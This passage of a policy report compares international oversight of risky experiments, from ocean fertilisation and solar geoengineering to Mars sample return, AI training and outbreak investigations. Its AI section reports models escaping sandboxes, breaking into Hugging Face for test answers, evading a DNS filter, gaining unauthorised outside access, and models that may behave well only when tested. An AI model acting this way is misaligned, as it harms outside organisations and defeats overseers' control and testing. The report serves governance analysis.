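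An amendment adopted in 2013 would turn this policy into law for the Protocol's members. They would have to forbid the types of marine geoengineering listed in an annex, except for research that passes an assessment. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilisation, not marine cloud brightening, in which ships spray sea salt to make clouds more reflective. The members are still discussing definitions for other techniques.

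Two thirds of the Protocol's members must accept the amendment before it enters into force. Britain was the first to accept it, and few have followed. It was still not in force when the members met in 2025. According to IMO, they drew up a plan at that meeting to increase ratifications.

No treaty in force specifically regulates peaceful solar geoengineering in the stratosphere. The general duty not to harm other states still applies, but the only global text on the subject is the non-binding guidance under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD).

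### Iron off British Columbia

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate from a fishing boat in the Pacific, west of Haida Gwaii. Old Massett, a Haida village, provided about 2.5 million Canadian dollars. The villagers hoped that more plankton would bring back the salmon, and Russ George, the American businessman who led the work, hoped to sell carbon credits. Satellites recorded a plankton bloom of up to 10,000 square kilometres, but it was hard to tell how much of it the iron had caused because the area also has natural blooms.

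The 2008 resolution was meant to prevent commercial projects like this one, and Canada belonged to both dumping treaties. But most of the world learned of the project only in October, when a British newspaper reported it. Canada's environment minister said officials had warned the company beforehand. Officials searched its offices the following year. Members of the dumping treaties expressed grave concern and, a year later, adopted the 2013 amendment. Nobody has shown that the iron did lasting damage, but no international body had been able to assess the project or stop it.

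Scientists who followed the rules had a harder time. In January 2009 a German research ship was on its way to fertilise a patch of the Southern Ocean with much less iron when the German government suspended the experiment. Critics pointed to a 2008 CBD decision, quoted by ETC Group, which exempts only small studies "within coastal waters". Limiting the exemption to coastal waters makes little scientific sense, because they usually have plenty of iron already. The government let the experiment go ahead after reviewers found no serious environmental danger.

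### Balloons and start-ups

Harvard scientists spent years planning a solar geoengineering experiment that would release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They cancelled a test of the equipment in Sweden in 2021 after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected to the project. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released any dust.

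In 2022 the founder of the American company Make Sunsets released two balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico, without asking the government and without instruments to show what happened to them. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. The company carried on in the United States, where a 1971 law requires people who modify the weather to report it but not to get permission. It pays for its flights by selling "cooling credits" to the public. Kloosterman (2026) reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

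Another private venture, Stardust, has much more money. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the company wants to sell to governments. It therefore has good reason to avoid annoying them, but its investors will presumably make money only if some government decides to use the technology.

Voluntary rules have mostly restrained people who depend on public money and a good reputation. In both fields, careful scientists had their experiments delayed or cancelled, while private projects from which researchers would learn much less went ahead.

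### More outdoor research, or a ban?

Gruener (2026) argues for research in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*. She writes that after six decades of papers, nobody can tell whether the world could use stratospheric aerosols responsibly or should rule them out. Her organisation, Reflective, has published a plan with 45 research activities meant to answer that question. Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that any decision would require better measurement tools.

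Outdoor trials could help answer questions that are hard to study with computer models or in laboratories, such as how quickly particles clump together after leaving an aircraft. The results might also give reasons not to use the technology. If a government facing deadly heat decided to use it anyway, other countries would want to know what to expect.

Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls on governments to renounce the technology and, as Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) notes, to stop funding research on it. Supporters of a ban on use doubt that nearly 200 countries could agree fairly on how much to cool the planet. They also fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Research might make use more likely by creating companies and careers that depend on the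 technology, and Stardust's funding partly supports that worry.

These positions are partly compatible, because governments could ban use and still allow small trials. The London Protocol amendment would do this for ocean fertilisation. A kilogram of dust is harmless, so the objections to releasing it are almost entirely political. Governments could answer some of them by keeping a public register of trials and limiting how much material anyone may release. They would be wise to do so soon, because the subject is becoming less taboo. According to Heatmap, more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit on climate interventions in Reykjavik in October 2026.

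### Bringing back samples from Mars

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid causing "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" by bringing back extraterrestrial matter, and to avoid contaminating other worlds. These duties also cover private missions, which governments must authorise and supervise under Article VI.

The treaty doesn't specify what precautions to take. Governments rely for that on the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body whose planetary protection policy sorts missions into five categories according to where they go and what they do. The fifth category is for missions that bring something back. COSPAR (2026), the current version, puts samples from Mars under "restricted Earth return", which involves the following precautions:

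- Nothing that has touched Mars may reach the Earth unless it has been sterilised or sealed in.
- The capsule must not break open when it lands.
- Scientists must keep the sample contained until they have tested it for life and biological hazards, or sterilised it.
- If the container may have failed on the way home and sterilisation is impossible, controllers should abandon the sample and keep the spacecraft away from both the Earth and the Moon.

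Under the last rule, an agency might have to throw away the result of a mission that cost billions, because a seal might have failed. No rule for colliders or influenza research requires anything comparable.

However, the policy is voluntary. COSPAR reviews missions only when states ask, and it cannot inspect or stop them. In the 2024 revision, it replaced "requirements" with "guidelines". COSPAR (2024) says that a new chapter on reporting was meant to "limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator" and to avoid concerns about holding confidential information. The panel that maintains the policy includes officials from NASA and the Chinese space agency, so agencies that fly the missions help write the guidance.

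#### A one-in-a-million target

COSPAR sets numerical limits for protecting Mars, such as an average of no more than 300 bacterial spores per square metre on an ordinary lander, but none for protecting the Earth. Planners of the joint American and European sample return mission set their own target of less than a one-in-a-million chance that a single unsterilised Martian particle above a certain size would escape.

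People planning how to contain samples from space first considered particles of at least 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest known free-living bacteria. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended lowering this to 0.01 micrometres, because viruses and the tiny packages that carry genes between some microbes are smaller than bacteria.

The target covers only the chance of a leak, which engineers can estimate by testing seals and dropping capsules. Nobody can calculate the chance that a sample contains life, or that Martian life could survive on Earth and do harm. The planners avoided that problem by treating the sample as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. Collider reviewers instead tried to show that a disaster was extremely unlikely, and had to defend every assumption.

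Some scientists think these precautions are excessive, because asteroid impacts have been knocking rocks off Mars for billions of years and some of those rocks have landed on Earth. This resembles the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders. COSPAR accepts similar reasoning for asteroids, whose samples need no containment if equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally.

But it doesn't make this exception for Mars. Most Martian meteorites have spent hundreds of thousands of years or more exposed to radiation in space, while a spacecraft would protect a fresh sample and deliver it within a few years. As with slow black holes, this difference between the natural version and the experiment could matter.

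#### Who will bring them back first?

China will probably be the first country to bring back samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch in 2028 and return in 2031 with at least 500 grams of material. Deng (2026), in *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces*, reports that engineers are building prototypes and that the mission's main scientific aim is to look for signs of life. China also plans a laboratory in Hefei to open, sterilise and test the samples. David (2026), in *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission*, reports that an official involved in the project said China would follow COSPAR's policy.

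NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting rocks on Mars since 2021, but the United States has no way to fetch them. The last plan for returning them, which NASA dropped in 2025, would have cost about $11 billion and taken until 2040 (David, 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). A new team will start looking for alternatives in January 2027 and report about a year later. It will consider whether NASA can remove "certain constraints" (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). Nothing indicates that containment is one of these constraints, but containment is expensive and NASA is under pressure to save money.

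### Does the precedent carry over?

Spacefaring states have accepted costly precautions against a hazard whose probability nobody can calculate. This is evidence that regulators can act before anyone has measured the risk, contrary to a common objection. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, and other experiments share only some of them.

| Experiment | Who could do it | Would outsiders notice beforehand? | What strict precautions would cost |
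|---|---|---|---|
| Mars sample return | A few space agencies | Yes, years ahead | Money and time |
| Large collider | A few laboratories | Yes, years ahead | Delay to an expensive machine |
| Full-scale solar geoengineering | Probably only wealthy states or groups of states | Probably | A possible way to limit warming |
| Small solar trial | Anyone with a balloon | Often not | Some useful data |
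| Mirror bacterium | A few skilled laboratories, at least at first | Probably not | Very little |
| Gain-of-function research | Many virology laboratories | Often not | Some research on pandemics |

*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This suggests that countries could agree on rules for full-scale solar geoengineering, since agreement is easier when few actors are involved. Agreement on small trials seems less likely because many more actors can run them, as Make Sunsets did with a few grams of sulphur dioxide.

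But there are also few large colliders, and governments never created similar rules for them. Timing may explain part of the difference. States signed the Outer Space Treaty two years before anyone brought back a rock from the Moon, so no laboratory had a finished project to defend. The first serious public review of collider risks came when RHIC was nearly ready to run. Scientists also benefit from keeping a Martian sample sealed, since a single microbe from Earth could ruin the search for life, while particle physicists get no such benefit from a safety review.

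Mirror bacteria may therefore be a better match than colliders, because governments could still set rules before anyone has a project to defend. But unlike a Mars mission, the work could go unnoticed in an ordinary building. Gain-of-function research is a poor match, because many laboratories already do it and depend on it for funding.

The Martian rules are also largely untested, because no mission has brought back a sample under restricted Earth return. NASA's earlier experience with the Moon was discouraging. The agency quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for three weeks in case they carried lunar microbes, but a diver had already opened their capsule in the Pacific, where any microbes inside could have escaped.

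Astronauts returning from Mars would be a harder case. The 2024 policy acknowledged that they or their equipment would "inevitably be exposed to Martian materials", and mission controllers could hardly abandon a crew in space as they would a leaking sample container. COSPAR recommends being able to quarantine the crew.

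## Which AI experiments fall under international monitoring?

No international body reviews AI experiments before they begin. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers, because it can demand information from the largest developers and fine them if they refuse. However, the law it enforces exempts much of the research done before a model's release. The United Nations has a panel that writes reports. Almost none of the international rules apply to military AI.

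### What counts as an AI experiment?

The most expensive AI experiments are large training runs. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, then gives it practice tasks and rewards it for succeeding. During this second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model may run programs or search for information before anyone knows how it will behave.

Developers also test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. They may switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI switched off the safeguards on two models and gave them hacking problems in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet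 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers.

A company can also use its models to do AI research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next until people can no longer check the results. The European Commission's panel of AI experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about this risk and about recent cases in which developers lost control of models.

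Finally, employees often use a model for ordinary work before the public can. At OpenAI, such a model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI regards moving a model out of isolation as a big change in risk.

All this happens before a model is released, and most AI rules begin to apply only at release. That timing suits AI models less well than products that are harmless until people buy them, because an unreleased model may be more capable than any on sale and may not have finished its safety training.

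### What do the scope clauses leave out?

#### The United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The resolution limits both to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and published their first report on 1 July 2026 (UN News, 2026). Governments discussed the report in Geneva the following week. They will meet again in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

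The report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, which covers international negotiations. The panel's job is to summarise existing research without prescribing policy. Civilian training runs are within its subject, but it has no power to question a company or visit a data centre, so it will learn about a run only if the developer or somebody else chooses to describe it.

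#### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed that year, but the convention binds only states that ratify it. It covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention entirely. Members also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The article also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

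OpenAI's models reached some private data when they broke into Hugging Face, and privacy is a human right, so a similar test in a member state might fall under the convention through that exception. Under Article 25, members are also to exchange useful information about AI's effects, including risks that have arisen in research, but only "as appropriate". The convention has no inspectors and sets no deadline for reporting an accident.

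#### The European Union

The EU AI Act has much more force, because it binds companies anywhere in the world that supply AI models in the EU. Its strictest requirements apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

The Act's exclusions for defence and research are as follows:

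- Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to an army and to the public, the civilian use stays within the Act.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that somebody develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

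The Act defines a real-world test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. This definition is hard to apply to a model that escapes from its sandbox, because the escape is usually not part of the intended purpose. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its models to break into another company.

Under the EU's rules on the most capable AI models, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, provided that the developer plans to supply the model in the EU. The Commission's guidelines also treat the main training run as the start of a model's life, so developers who intend to supply a model there have some duties while they are still building it.

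The Act's preamble is less clear about models that a company never releases. One recital exempts models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Its next sentence states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so lawyers can cite the recital for or against applying those duties to internal models.

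OpenAI takes a fairly narrow view of what is covered. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's process for systemic risks to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might get around human oversight.

#### The first enforcement test

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office soon used them to request information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and from Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether the companies test models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Some lawyers say that the research exemption puts such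 tests outside the office's authority.

Specialists also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, think it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure. The answer may depend on which models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of the damage. A company that used only research models it didn't plan to release would have a stronger case for an exemption.

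The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to the main kinds of AI experiment.

| Experiment | UN panel and Dialogue | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large civilian training run | May discuss it, but cannot demand information | Outside, unless testing could interfere with rights | Developer must give notice if the model will cross the threshold and is meant for the EU market |
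| Test of an unreleased model for dangerous abilities | Same | Same | Disputed |
| AI research by AI inside a company | Same | Unclear, because the model is already in use | Mostly outside if the model will never be sold |
| Staff use before release | Same | Unclear for the same reason | Disputed |
| Any of these for purely military purposes | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Even where the Act applies, the AI Office can fine a company and order it to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it cannot halt the experiment itself, such as a training run in California. The office is also small. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

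### The safety report and the network of institutes

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the UN panel. According to foxxelabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, along with 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

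One of its findings is that models have become better at telling a test from real use. A model might therefore behave well only while being tested, so both pre-release tests and an inspector's standard tests could give misleadingly good results.

The report does not recommend policies, and companies do not have to share private data for it. It also appears too rarely to warn anyone about a particular experiment. The 2026 edition came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

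National AI institutes have more direct contact with the experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes. It later dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

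The network's members have tested models together to check whether they get the same results. In their third exercise, published in July 2025, they studied how AI agents handled fraud, sensitive information and cyberattacks in several languages. This groundwork is useful because governments would struggle to enforce a limit on dangerous abilities if their laboratories measured those abilities differently. But the network cannot make a company hand over a model, and China is not a member.

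### Compute thresholds

A law on AI experiments needs a way to identify the risky ones in advance. Lawmakers often use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

A developer can estimate the figure before starting by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. For example, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion fragments needs about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month, if each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

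Compute appeals to regulators because it is known early and a developer cannot easily hide 10,000 chips. The United States briefly used it to decide which planned training runs companies had to report. An executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

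#### How quickly does a threshold wear out?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take a ninth of that after two years, or 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. About five weeks later, developers could train an equally capable model without crossing the EU's threshold.

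The assumed rate is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (range: 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year.

| Compute needed halves every | Amount needed after two years, starting from 10<sup>26</sup> | Time to fall to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
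| 5 months | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 47 months |

These figures come from models built between 2012 and 2023, and progress may have sped up since. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate doesn't belong in the calculation above, because it measures the cost of running a model, not the computation used to train it. But it gives little reason to expect the threshold to last longer than the table suggests.

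A compute threshold is still useful for some purposes after it becomes outdated. The first model with a new and dangerous ability will probably come from one of the largest training runs, so regulators are likely to hear about it. They are less likely to hear about cheaper models that later match its abilities. The Commission can lower the threshold, although this would cover more harmless models. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

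Compute is also a poor guide to experiments that happen after training. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes comparatively little computation, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test. A company can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by having many copies work together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one famous mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞.

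OpenAI now proposes to measure models' performance more directly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of thresholds that developers would agree on, proving that their safeguards work before crossing each one. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Better training methods would not make such a threshold outdated, because they would improve the score too. However, nobody can measure a model's perplexity before training it, so regulators would still need to use compute or something similar to decide which runs to watch. OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first threshold.

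### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. But it found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which turns website names into addresses, and used the gap to send a question to a public chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

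This incident did no known damage, but like the failed air filter in a virus laboratory, it matters because the next failure might be worse. OpenAI had a written argument that the training run was safe, but a central assumption in that argument was wrong. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company admitted in a report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

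#### Who knew, and who had to be told?

OpenAI's staff learned of the incident almost at once, and newspapers reported it within a week. Four days before the incident, the company had introduced a policy of publishing straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, said the company was doing this voluntarily because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

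The EU's reporting duty probably did not apply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Act as requiring developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But the definition of a serious incident reproduced by DLA Piper (2025) requires actual harm: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A question to a chatbot is none of these, and the research exemption might have protected OpenAI anyway.

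Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI had filed no official EU report on an earlier incident that month, called RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

California also has a reporting law. According to Arnold and Llerena, it defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agent in September got around a control, but it is debatable whether it deceived anyone, and one question to a chatbot is weak evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition,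 but their laws were not yet in force.

More broadly, Arnold and Llerena argue that a company has to know how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether to report it, even though the purpose of a report is to help governments find that out. By comparison, the International Health Regulations (IHR) let officials report an unusual event before they understand its cause. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt.

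No treaty required OpenAI or the US government to tell any other country about the incident. The IHR did not apply, because the incident could not have made anyone ill, and the 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities are not binding. The legal scholar Bryan Druzin and his colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause a catastrophe, but even if they are right, no international body was set up to receive a report.

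#### Was voluntary disclosure good enough?

OpenAI detected the problem, stopped work even though this set it back, and published an account. A legal duty might not have produced a faster or more detailed account. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented incidents of this kind. If they are right, better engineering may be more urgent than a new inspectorate.

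But only OpenAI could decide whether to stop and when to start again. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group makes recommendations about safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A less careful developer could have fixed the filter quietly and continued training. Companies that disclose voluntarily also face more criticism than secretive ones, which gives them a reason to stop cooperating.

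The engineering argument may even favour inspection. An outside engineer can check whether a training computer is connected to the internet, even though nobody yet knows how to inspect a model's intentions. The check would be similar to inspecting the seals and air filters of a virus laboratory.

OpenAI itself has asked for stricter rules. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. A law requiring this would apply before harm occurs, but it would not settle whether anyone outside the company reads the documents and can reject them.

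### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement between their governments would cover most potentially catastrophic AI experiments. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

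A channel lets one government warn the other but doesn't require either to do so. Neither government appears to have published a definition of "incident". If the word covers only attacks or accidents that cross a border, neither country would have had to mention the OpenAI agent's question to a chatbot. A channel also doesn't help a government learn what is happening inside its own companies, which it would need to know before it could warn the other.

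Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

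The promise about military decisions would fill part of the gap left by the UN, the Council of Europe and the EU, none of which covers military AI. But it concerns how armies use AI systems and would not limit how either country trains or tests them.

### Treaties on training runs

Some researchers want a treaty that would limit training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one of the strictest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors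 could monitor.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed moving the most dangerous work to one international laboratory, the only one that would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Inspectors would then have only one site to check, but the consortium's members would have to trust the laboratory's staff with an extraordinary amount of power.

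#### How inspectors might check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to verify limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would visit a sample of the chips and check whether the log could have produced the saved records. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a secret data centre.

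AI training may be easier to find than work on a modified virus, because very few companies can make advanced chips. A large data centre also uses as much electricity as a city and is visible from space.

#### The case against

The main technical objection is that compute thresholds erode as training becomes more efficient. Sixteen H100 chips would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so clusters that small hardly matter now. But if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls a hundredfold in about four and a half years. Sixteen chips could then match a model at today's limit in 18 days. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and would also restrict research on more efficient training methods. That would slow the erosion, but inspectors would have to police ideas and publications as well as machines, which would be much harder and which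 many scientists would find intolerable.

Another objection is that a ban would sacrifice large benefits. Mirror bacteria have few uses, whereas large AI models already help with medicine, mathematics and software. People who think a catastrophe is fairly likely will see a delay of some years as a small loss, but those who think it unlikely have little reason to accept one. They disagree mostly about the size of the risk, which better inspection technology would not settle.

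Governments may also refuse to let foreigners inspect their defence or intelligence computers. If a treaty exempted military computers, as existing AI rules do, a country could move a forbidden training run to a military site. Without an exemption, the United States and China would each have to admit inspectors to some of their most secret facilities. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. The incident channel and the talk of guardrails are a change of tone but far from consent to inspections.

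A modest agreement therefore has better prospects than a ban. States could require notice of the largest training runs and reports of every serious containment failure, including those that harm nobody. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for governments to help with monitoring and encourage international collaboration, so at least one leading developer might support such an agreement. Although notice would not prevent a reckless experiment, a government that heard about the next escape within a day could warn the companies and countries most likely to be affected, which might otherwise have to discover it themselves, as Hugging Face did in July.

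## What happens to experiments that fall between regimes?

Experiments that fall between regimes usually go ahead under whatever national rules apply. Other countries hear about the work when someone publishes it or something goes wrong. Most such experiments end harmlessly, which is one reason governments have left the gaps open. The gaps have several causes, so closing one kind may not close another.

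### Six kinds of gap

- Nobody named the subject. No treaty mentions particle colliders.
- The rule is about a different purpose. The treaty on environmental modification bans only hostile uses.
- The rule is about different people. Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher at Stanford, told the news service Science|Business that many American oversight requirements are tied to public funding, which leaves out privately funded work.
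- The rule starts at a different stage. WHO (2026) wants every country to be able to detect new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance by 2030. Even if that works perfectly, an experiment that caused the threat will already have gone wrong.
- The state never joined. The BWC had 188 members in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). Israel, which has a large biotechnology industry, is not one of them.
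- The rule exists, but nobody can carry it out. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, point out that the BWC has no trained auditors, data systems or procedures for evaluating laboratories.

One project can fall into several gaps at once. The team that recreated horsepox used a virus that the smallpox rules did not name, had a peaceful purpose and received some private money. Extra inspectors would not have helped, because no international rule gave them anything to inspect. By contrast, the BWC's ban on weapons is worded broadly enough but has no inspectors.

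Monitoring capacity can also disappear. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board has assessed the world's readiness for pandemics since 2018. It is due to close in 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN member states have an unmissable responsibility to better protect us*, and governments may not replace it.

### When nobody knows where an outbreak came from

Suppose a new disease appears in a city where a laboratory studies related viruses. The disease may have come from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. The WHO investigates outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks, but neither has clear authority to investigate a suspected laboratory accident.

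UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains the UN procedure, which the General Assembly created in 1987. If any member state reports a possible use of chemical or biological weapons, the Secretary-General may send a team to investigate. The mechanism has no standing team, so he would call on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated.

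NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* describes the trigger as a formal allegation by a state that a weapon was used. No state has ever made one about a biological weapon. The evidence is hard to collect, and the accusation is about as serious as one government can make against another. Even a widely suspected leak from a civilian laboratory doesn't qualify, because nobody used a weapon.

The WHO has more room to act, but according to NTI, it is still deciding how far to go when signs point to an accident or an attack. If governments start to see it as a police force, they may tell it less about outbreaks.

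#### The search in Wuhan

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly called for an effort to identify the source of the COVID-19 virus. The WHO and China agreed on the terms of a joint mission that July, and the international experts travelled to China early the next year. When they visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, staff assured them that it followed proper safety procedures. The experts did not inspect the laboratories, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), and they left without identifying the virus's origin.

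A scientific advisory group of 27 experts, which the WHO set up later in 2021, wrote the *Independent assessment*. The group met 52 times. On its recommendation, the WHO asked China for health records of laboratory staff, safety documents and interviews with employees. It also asked for 508 genetic sequences from early patients. China refused the request for laboratory records and had not released the sequences when the group published its report in June 2025.

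The group concluded that the available evidence best supports an animal origin. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution. But it could not assess whether an accident had happened in a laboratory or during fieldwork, because it lacked the necessary records. The lack of records doesn't make an accident likely, but it meant that the experts had almost no evidence about one to compare with the evidence for an animal origin.

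Like China, the United States and Germany withheld information the group had asked for, in their case the data behind their intelligence assessments. In an American review from 2021, four intelligence bodies leaned towards natural infection with low confidence, while one favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. They all agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. To trigger the Secretary-General's mechanism, a government would therefore have had to make an accusation that the American agencies rejected.

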